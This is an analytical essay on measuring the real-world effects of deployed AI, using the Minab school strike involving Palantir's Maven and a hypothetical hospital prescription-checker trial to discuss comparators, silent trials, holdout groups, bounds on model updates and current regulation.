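In March, Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. According to this account, the compound was a fixed target, and staff had probably put it on a list long before the war. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two, but they had little reason to doubt the record without comparing old and new satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a web search could have revealed the school.

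In September, Bloomberg published an investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays that Maven helped staff put together target lists in minutes that would once have taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged no problem with the school.

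Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies people have missed.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's account concerns the source of the error, and there is good evidence that people caused it, since the record was years out of date before anyone opened it in Maven. Bloomberg's officials explain why nobody caught it. If staff assumed the record was sound because they saw no warning, that is automation bias, which can occur even when the software works as its maker promised. Palantir's statement concerns what the company had agreed to provide. It may be a good defense against a breach of contract claim, but it doesn't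 show whether officers would have checked the record themselves without Maven.

The new feature suggests that the check was technically possible. It doesn't prove that the old version was defective, because a company can improve a product that met its specification. The question of who should have made sure that software or staff carried out the check concerns the whole deployment package.

Nobody has published what part Maven played in choosing this target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The school could have been one of them, or officers could have taken the whole compound from the old list and used Maven only to plan the attack.

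### Four counterfactuals

Without Maven, the outdated record would still have existed. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. The base also seems to have been a priority. Reuters examined the surrounding 5 kilometres and found that missiles hit only the school and at least six of the base's buildings in the first three days of the war, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A smaller campaign planned by hand might well have included the same buildings.

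On the other hand, staff who had to prepare each target by hand might have spent an hour with the images and noticed the football pitch, and they could not have relied on software to warn them. To judge how likely this was, an investigator would need Maven's logs, which should show who or what proposed the target, whether the screen gave the date of the imagery, and how long anyone looked at it. A counterfactual replay could also test whether Maven's vision models would have detected the difference between the 2013 and 2018 images, but it couldn't show what tired officers would have done without Maven.

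Before the war, the Pentagon cut about 90% of the staff whose job was to reduce civilian casualties. It cut Central Command's team from ten to one, though ProPublica reports that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If the team had four weeks to check 1,000 targets, ten people working 40 hours a week could spend about an hour and a half on each, while one person would have less than ten minutes. The school's website had been online for years, so even ten minutes might have been enough if somebody had thought to search for it. The most important factor may have been that nobody was assigned to look for civilians at this site.

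The evidence makes it plausible that the full team would have saved the school. But The Decoder reports that the military reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and some of those reviews probably took place while the team still had ten people. We don't know which targets the team used to check, how often it found mistakes, or whether commanders listened. We also don't know how many of the refilled posts were occupied on 28 February.

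The analyst's note from 2019 is the most direct evidence that one change, linking the databases, could have prevented the strike. MIDB, the official target database, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Military experts told Albergotti that if the military had identified the building as a school, it would have taken it off the list.

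Linking the databases might still not have prevented the strike. Public reports mention the analyst's note about changes at the site but don't give its exact wording. "This is now a primary school" would probably have stopped the strike, while "new wall and entrance, possible change of use" might have led to nothing. If a linked system had an 80% chance of showing the note to a reviewer, and the reviewer had a 75% chance of acting on it, the link would have given the school a 60% chance of being spared. These figures are invented, but an investigator could estimate the real ones from what happened to similar notes in databases that were already connected.

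It's unclear whether the AI system or the process around it caused this failure. Maven is meant to bring scattered data together, and it arguably failed to do so here. But Palantir may never have had permission to connect the analyst's tool, in which case the Pentagon's decision about access was to blame.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Commanders then ordered an opening attack so large that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. A slower tempo, with half as many targets in the same period, would have given the same staff twice as long to finalise each one.

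Extra time helps only if people use it to question the record. This record had been wrong for about a decade, and reviewers with plenty of time had missed the error or left it uncorrected. It is unclear whether staff carried out the optional target vetting before the strike. A former intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. If staff did vet the target, a slower campaign might have changed nothing. The Pentagon could learn more by checking its own records to see whether reviewers who had more time removed more targets from the list, while accounting for people usually spending longer on doubtful targets.

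These counterfactuals overlap because Maven made the faster tempo possible, and the tempo made it harder for a small staff to check every site. As with the car crash in Tempe, any one of several changes might have prevented the deaths, so we can't add up their contributions or give the AI a percentage. On the published evidence, a linked database or an official assigned to look for civilians would have been more likely to save the school than removing Maven and leaving the rest of the campaign unchanged. That judgement could change if the logs show that the AI proposed the target.

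### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Minab is also one of the best examples for people who think AI could make war less deadly for civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software could test such assumptions by comparing every site on a target list with recent satellite images, public maps and local websites, and flagging any that seem to have changed for a person to check. Human analysts will never have time to do this every week for thousands of sites. Targeting without AI has a bad record too. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people.

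Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which sometimes kill people but have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Palantir has begun to make a similar case. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The argument holds if AI, though imperfect, does better than overworked people using old photographs.

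The comparison with cars leaves out the number of strikes. A safer car doesn't usually lead its owner to drive ten times as far, but a faster targeting system may lead a commander to strike ten times as many targets. If AI multiplies the number of strikes by *k* and reduces deaths per strike by a fraction *r*, total deaths fall only if

*k* × (1 − *r*) < 1

Strikes in Somalia rose by a factor of 2.4. To keep the death toll at 25, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, but they rose by 32%. Maven probably accounts for only part of the rise in strikes, and its early models were poor, so these figures don't refute the argument. They do show how much precision would have to improve to keep deaths from rising if an army used AI mainly to strike more targets. A faster campaign could also save lives by ending a war sooner, but the war on Iran was still going on nearly nine months after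 that first day.

Better detection can also harm civilians if nobody checks what the software has found. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Without Maven, the men in the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. Shabibi reports that they were three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a man named Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show that the people inside were fighters.

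Published accuracy figures don't settle the matter. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%, or fewer than 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. Those figures are old, and today's models are probably much better. But even current figures would measure only object recognition, and the error in Minab was of a different kind.

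The proposal to use AI to find schools and hospitals on target lists is much stronger than the claim that AI targeting has already saved civilians. The military could test the proposal without striking anyone by running the software on old lists that contain mistakes analysts are now known to have made. The tool would need to flag Minab without raising too many false alarms. If it also flagged 400 of 1,000 genuine military sites, staff working to a deadline might start dismissing its warnings, as nurses do when too many alarms are false. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

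Nobody can tell whether AI has reduced harm in practice without counting the harm. In May 2026, the head of Central Command told a senator that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties in Iran apart from Minab, and that it had no "indications" of others. Iranian opposition media had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in the war, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). The military also may not know which deaths involved AI. The February 2024 strikes in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Moore had publicly credited Maven with helping to identify the targets, but Central Command later said that it "did not know" about the use of AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

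## What evidence to demand after deployment

Before switching a system on, an organisation has to decide what to record, because later analysis cannot recover records that nobody kept. Few seem to have worked this out. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

A hospital, police force or army should demand eight things:

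| Evidence | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A named comparator | Crediting the model with what new staff or a simple rule would have achieved |
| A dated log of concurrent changes | Mistaking the effect of a new hospice or a new way of counting for the effect of the AI |
| Silent running before launch | Launching a model that fails on local data or sends more alerts than staff can answer |
| A holdout group or staged rollout after launch | Guessing what would have happened without the AI |
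| Measures at each step from output to action | Scrapping a good model because nobody acts on its output |
| Records of overrides and checking time | Mistaking automatic approval for human review |
| Event logs fit for replay | Blaming the wrong person or component after a harmful event |
| Harm thresholds fixed in advance | Calling any amount of harm acceptable once it has happened |

The first thing to demand is a comparator, because every later number depends on it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so that nobody credits the AI with gains that came from the people or the workflow. A buyer also needs to know how well people do with a simple rule. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI advice in clinics, begins with a record of governance, training and workflow. These change during a deployment, so the record needs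 a dated entry for each change.

### Planning the trial of a prescription checker

A hypothetical group of twelve hospitals admits 100,000 patients a year. Last year, drug errors seriously harmed 12 in every 10,000 of them. The group plans to buy a model that reads each prescription and warns a pharmacist if it looks dangerous. The group is also hiring evening pharmacists and setting a 20-minute target for answering warnings. Managers expect the extra pharmacists alone to reduce serious harm to 10 per 10,000, and the supplier says its model will halve the remaining harm.

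The trial will compare the new process with and without the model's warnings. Older software that flags doses above a fixed maximum will stay on for everyone, so the trial will measure what the model adds to the pharmacists and that simple rule.

The group wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per 10,000 with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of patients it needs is

patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

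The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.0005, this is about 7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.00000025, or 47,000 patients per arm. One year's admissions are just enough. If the model reduced harm only from 10 to 8 per 10,000 patients, the trial would need about 350,000 patients per arm and take seven years.

A computer will randomly select the admissions for which the pharmacist sees the model's warnings. The group accepts some carry-over between patients because randomising whole hospitals would leave only twelve to compare.

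Warnings can also do harm, for example by delaying an urgent drug while a pharmacist checks it. The group therefore writes down its conditions for keeping the model. The 95% confidence intervals must show a reduction in serious harm and rule out an increase of 25 per 10,000 in urgent doses given more than an hour late. An independent committee will review the counts every three months and can stop the trial early. It will use a significance threshold stricter than 5%, because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely.

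### What a silent trial can show

Before the launch, the model runs silently for eight weeks. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes silent trials as useful for checking a model's local performance, choosing thresholds and testing whether the model fits the hospital's systems. The paper also introduces CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), an international consortium developing guidance for silent trials.

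A silent trial can catch faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The new patients were younger, and a different share had the problem on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format, because the team had trained the model on JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

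During silent running in the invented hospitals, the group finds that one site records some doses in micrograms, which the model reads as milligrams. They fix this before any pharmacist sees a false warning.

Silent running also shows how many warnings staff will have to answer and what they do without them. Here, pharmacists correct about a quarter of the prescriptions that the model flags, so its warnings could help only with the other three-quarters. But the group can't learn from this whether pharmacists will heed the warnings, ignore them or trust them too much. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British study, notes that hiding the AI system's output eliminated the risk of automation bias. It also meant that the study couldn't measure that bias. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*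 (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) concludes that silent running can't determine whether care improves once staff act on the output.

Most silent trials don't study staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025, and nearly all reported AUC or similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians on site found, and relatively few discussed how people would use it. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the consortium wants to widen silent trials to include human factors. A hospital could include them by showing pharmacists the warnings on old prescriptions, though the pharmacists would know that no patient was at risk.

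Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory for AI tools in medicine (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). That would be a sensible minimum, as long as regulators didn't accept a good silent trial as evidence of benefit.

### The trial year

After a year, the group has these results:

| Per 50,000 admissions | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
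|---|---|---|
| Warnings the model generated | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Warnings a pharmacist opened | 0 | 1,900 |
| Flagged prescriptions corrected in time | 500 | 900 |
| Urgent doses more than an hour late | 300 | 360 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 50 | 30 |

Showing the warnings prevented 4 serious harms per 10,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.5) and caused 12 late doses per 10,000 (2 to 22). Both results meet the conditions. If the group had shown every warning and compared that year with the previous one, it would have seen serious harms fall from 12 to 6 per 10,000 and might have credited the model with the whole drop.

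The measures at each step show where to look for further gains. Pharmacists opened nearly every warning, so more reminders would achieve little. They left 1,100 flagged prescriptions unchanged, but many of those warnings were wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that agreement with a model may reflect good judgement or too much trust, so the group has a panel review a sample of the warnings.

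The panel finds that pharmacists accepted 5% of wrong warnings in the first three months and 15% in the last three, while the typical checking time fell from 90 seconds to 25. The model prevented 14 serious harms in the first half of the year but only 6 in the second, a drop that could be due to chance. Habituation is one possible explanation. Another is a staffing cut recorded in the log of concurrent changes. In the seventh month, managers reduced the number of evening pharmacists at each hospital from two to one. The cut affected both groups of patients, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it may have made the warnings less effective.

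The group keeps the model and restores the second pharmacist. It also investigates the 30 serious harms in the group with warnings. In one case, a pharmacist dismissed a correct warning after four seconds. The event log shows that she had eleven other warnings open. The group would not have known this if it had stored only the model's output.

### When the supplier updates the model

The next spring, the supplier releases a new version, which the trial did not test. If a company approves each update based only on its scores in stored tests, it stops learning whether those scores still predict results in use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends testing a random fraction of approved updates in an experiment.

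In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use a trial of an earlier version of an AI system to bound the effect of a new version. They run the new version on the trial's patients and look for arms in which staff received the output it would have given. They then use the outcomes in those arms as evidence about the new version.

There are two difficulties. The new version may warn about patients for whom no arm of the trial gave a warning, so nobody has seen what happens when staff get one. And even where the outputs match, staff may respond differently, because they trust a more accurate model more. Chen and Oberst therefore make three assumptions:

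- The same output from a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome.
- When the model gives no warning, staff act as they would if there were no model.
- The outcome has a known best and worst value, which serve as the limits wherever the trial has no matching data.

Suppose the new prescription checker is more accurate overall and issues warnings for the same 400 admissions per 10,000 as the old version, plus 50 more.

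| Admissions per 10,000 | Serious harms, warnings hidden | Serious harms, old version | Possible serious harms, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,550 with no warning from either version | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 with a warning from both | 7 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 50 with a warning only from the new version | 1 | 1 | 0 to 50 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 2 to 55 |

The new version differs from the old on only one admission in 200, yet under the bounds it could be much better or much worse than no warnings. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic, but prove that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

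The second assumption fails if pharmacists check less carefully when they see no warning. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because the 9,600 admissions without a warning from the old version had 3 serious harms in both arms. The first assumption is more doubtful, since staff who trust a model more will also follow it more readily when it is wrong.

In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, a follow-up with Oberst, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) replace it with two assumptions. The first is that greater trust improves the outcome when the output is correct and worsens it when the output is wrong. The second is that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also measure accuracy separately for different kinds of patient. Suppose a panel finds that 40 of the 50 new warnings are correct, and that the one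 patient harmed was among those 40. Correct warnings can't add to that one harm, but all 10 patients with wrong warnings could still suffer harm. If both versions are equally accurate on the 400 shared warnings, those account for 3 harms as before. The range narrows from 2–55 to 5–16, which still includes the 10 harms that would occur without the model.

In a simulation based on data from the Dane County bail trial, Zhang and colleagues' bounds were 0.33 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for the earlier method. But their method requires knowing which output would have been correct for each patient, and the output itself must not change that. It therefore works for a dangerous prescription but not for an alert about deterioration, because staff who respond well to the alert prevent the deterioration.

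Zhang and colleagues also calculate bounds without a trial, using records from before the deployment as the comparison group. This has the same problems as a before-and-after comparison.

A hospital shouldn't accept an updated model just because it is more accurate. Chen and Oberst simulate four kinds of patient. Alerts help the sickest only slightly, because doctors are already watching them, and help the others much more. Their figures imply 48% survival with a model that is 62.5% accurate and alerts mainly for the sickest, but 71% with one that is 47.5% accurate and alerts for the others. They recommend testing several models in the first trial, which leaves fewer cases without data and lets researchers check the assumptions.

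Another option is a small new trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that reuses old data where two versions of a model agree and recruits more patients mainly where they disagree. In simulated breast screening trials, this reduced enrolment by 46.6%. The reduction depends on how similar the versions are. In the pairs of models compared, between 2.5% and 64.8% of the new model's highest-risk cases were also among the older model's. The design assumes that clinicians respond to both versions in the same way, so it doesn't account for differences in how much they trust each one.

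The hospital group can use this approach by randomising only the 50 new warnings per 10,000 admissions. It would then have about 500 warnings a year to study, which is too few to measure an effect on serious harm but enough to show whether pharmacists correct more of the prescriptions.

### Ethics, cost and secrecy

The trial's estimate implies that 20 patients in the holdout group suffered serious harm that they would have avoided if their doctors had seen the warnings. This is a strong objection to holdout groups, but nobody knew at the start that the warnings would help. Alerts that doctors expect to help can fail or do harm, as the kidney injury trials showed. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

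Withholding warnings becomes harder to justify as evidence of their benefit grows. Keeping 10% of admissions in a holdout group after the trial would lead to about 4 extra serious harms a year. That group would have only about 10 serious harms a year in total, so it would take many years to show whether the model's benefit had changed. The hospitals would do better to show all the warnings they have tested and randomise only those a new version adds.

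A holdout group can also benefit later patients by providing undistorted data for retraining the model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, prove that with a well-chosen group size, total costs need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean four times the cost. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that the alternatives are never updating the model or updating it without a holdout group. Each of the three options violates some ethical principle, so hospitals have to weigh the risks.

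Trials are also cheaper now that hospitals can randomise alerts within their record systems. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a three-month trial at UCLA Health of an alert about unnecessary repeat blood tests. The alert sharply reduced these orders, and the hospital then switched it on for everyone. In *Development to implementation to evaluation*, Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) used the record system's standard tools to build a trial of a machine-learning tool at six hospitals. These methods make it cheap to assign patients and count orders, but having a panel decide which patients suffered harm from a drug error will still be expensive.

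Small trials can also improve the process around an alert. At NYU Langone Health, according to *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, rewording a vaccination alert hardly changed how often it appeared. Staff then removed the dismiss button and suppressed the alert in areas where patients were having procedures. Alerts per patient per day fell from 23.1 to 7.3, with no drop in vaccination orders.

The hospitals can compare their two groups without seeing the model's code, so the comparison doesn't require suppliers to reveal trade secrets. Replay requires a contract under which the supplier keeps every old version and runs it on request. Armies and police forces have stronger reasons for secrecy. They could give their logs to an inspector with security clearance and publish only totals, such as the number of strikes with and without AI and the civilian deaths from each. Even totals might help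 an enemy, so an army might have to delay publishing them, but it should still keep the logs.

### Harms too rare to count

During the trial year, pharmacists received 2,000 warnings, and no patient died because a pharmacist followed a wrong one. That result is compatible with a risk of up to about 3 deaths in 2,000 warnings. If the true risk per warning is *p*, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* warnings is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When every warning is shown, the hospitals will have 4,000 a year, and a risk at that upper limit would mean about 6 deaths a year.

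The group would need 30,000 warnings without a death to rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000. It could reach that number sooner by pooling its records with other hospitals that use the same version and a similar process. It can also count near misses, such as cases where a wrong warning led a pharmacist to stop a vital drug and a doctor then restored it. Near misses are a useful sign of danger, but the number of near misses per death is usually unknown. For the rarest harms, the group has to investigate every case, and a low count alone is not evidence of safety.

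### When a trial is impossible

An army can't reasonably draw lots to decide which strikes get a civilian-harm check, and a small police force may have too few cases to randomise. Weaker evidence is acceptable then if the organisation limits its claims to match:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The package changed outcomes, if early and late sites would otherwise have followed the same trend |
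| Comparison around a threshold | The alert and the response to it changed outcomes for people who scored close to the threshold |
| Time series with a comparison site and a log of other changes | Outcomes changed when the package arrived, by more than they did elsewhere |
| Before-and-after totals | Outcomes changed, for unknown reasons |
| Silent running | The model is accurate on local cases |
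| Replay of one event | A different output would probably have changed what happened in that case, or probably not |

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend designs like the first three when a hospital can't randomise. The hospital should change its staffing and procedures some months before switching on the model, to help isolate the model's effect.

Weaker evidence should also mean a more cautious deployment. A supplier with only before-and-after totals can say that harm fell after hospitals bought its product. Those totals may justify a limited pilot that the buyer can easily reverse, but they don't justify cutting the staff who would catch the model's mistakes.

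### What the law requires

Current rules ask for much less. None of these four requires a comparator or a record of concurrent changes:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | High-risk requirements not yet in force | Providers collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device reporting | In force | Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to |
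| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is outside those sections. But it is meant to check that high-risk systems meet the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little effect until those requirements apply.

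Article 72 requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how a system interacts with other AI systems, but it has no similar requirement for staffing or incentives. A provider could therefore comply by showing that its model remained accurate, without finding out whether patients were better off. The postponed requirements also include automatic event logs, which organisations using a system must keep for at least six months. These logs would help with replay, but they needn't show how busy the staff were. The Act does not apply to military systems, and police forces don't have to give providers sensitive operational data.

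In the United States, the FDA can order a follow-up study of a particular device, which may include a comparison group, but it has no general requirement for one. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of FDA-approved AI tools lack prospective surveillance. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in the real world, including how people's use of a device affects its performance, but the request imposed no duties.

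*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates for the two state laws. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, so neither would normally cover the prescription checker. Their incident reports can alert a regulator to a new danger, but without a count of uses and a comparator, they can't show whether AI has made harm more or less common. A regulator could start to fix this by requiring each report to state how often people used the system, what they would have used instead, and what else had recently changed.
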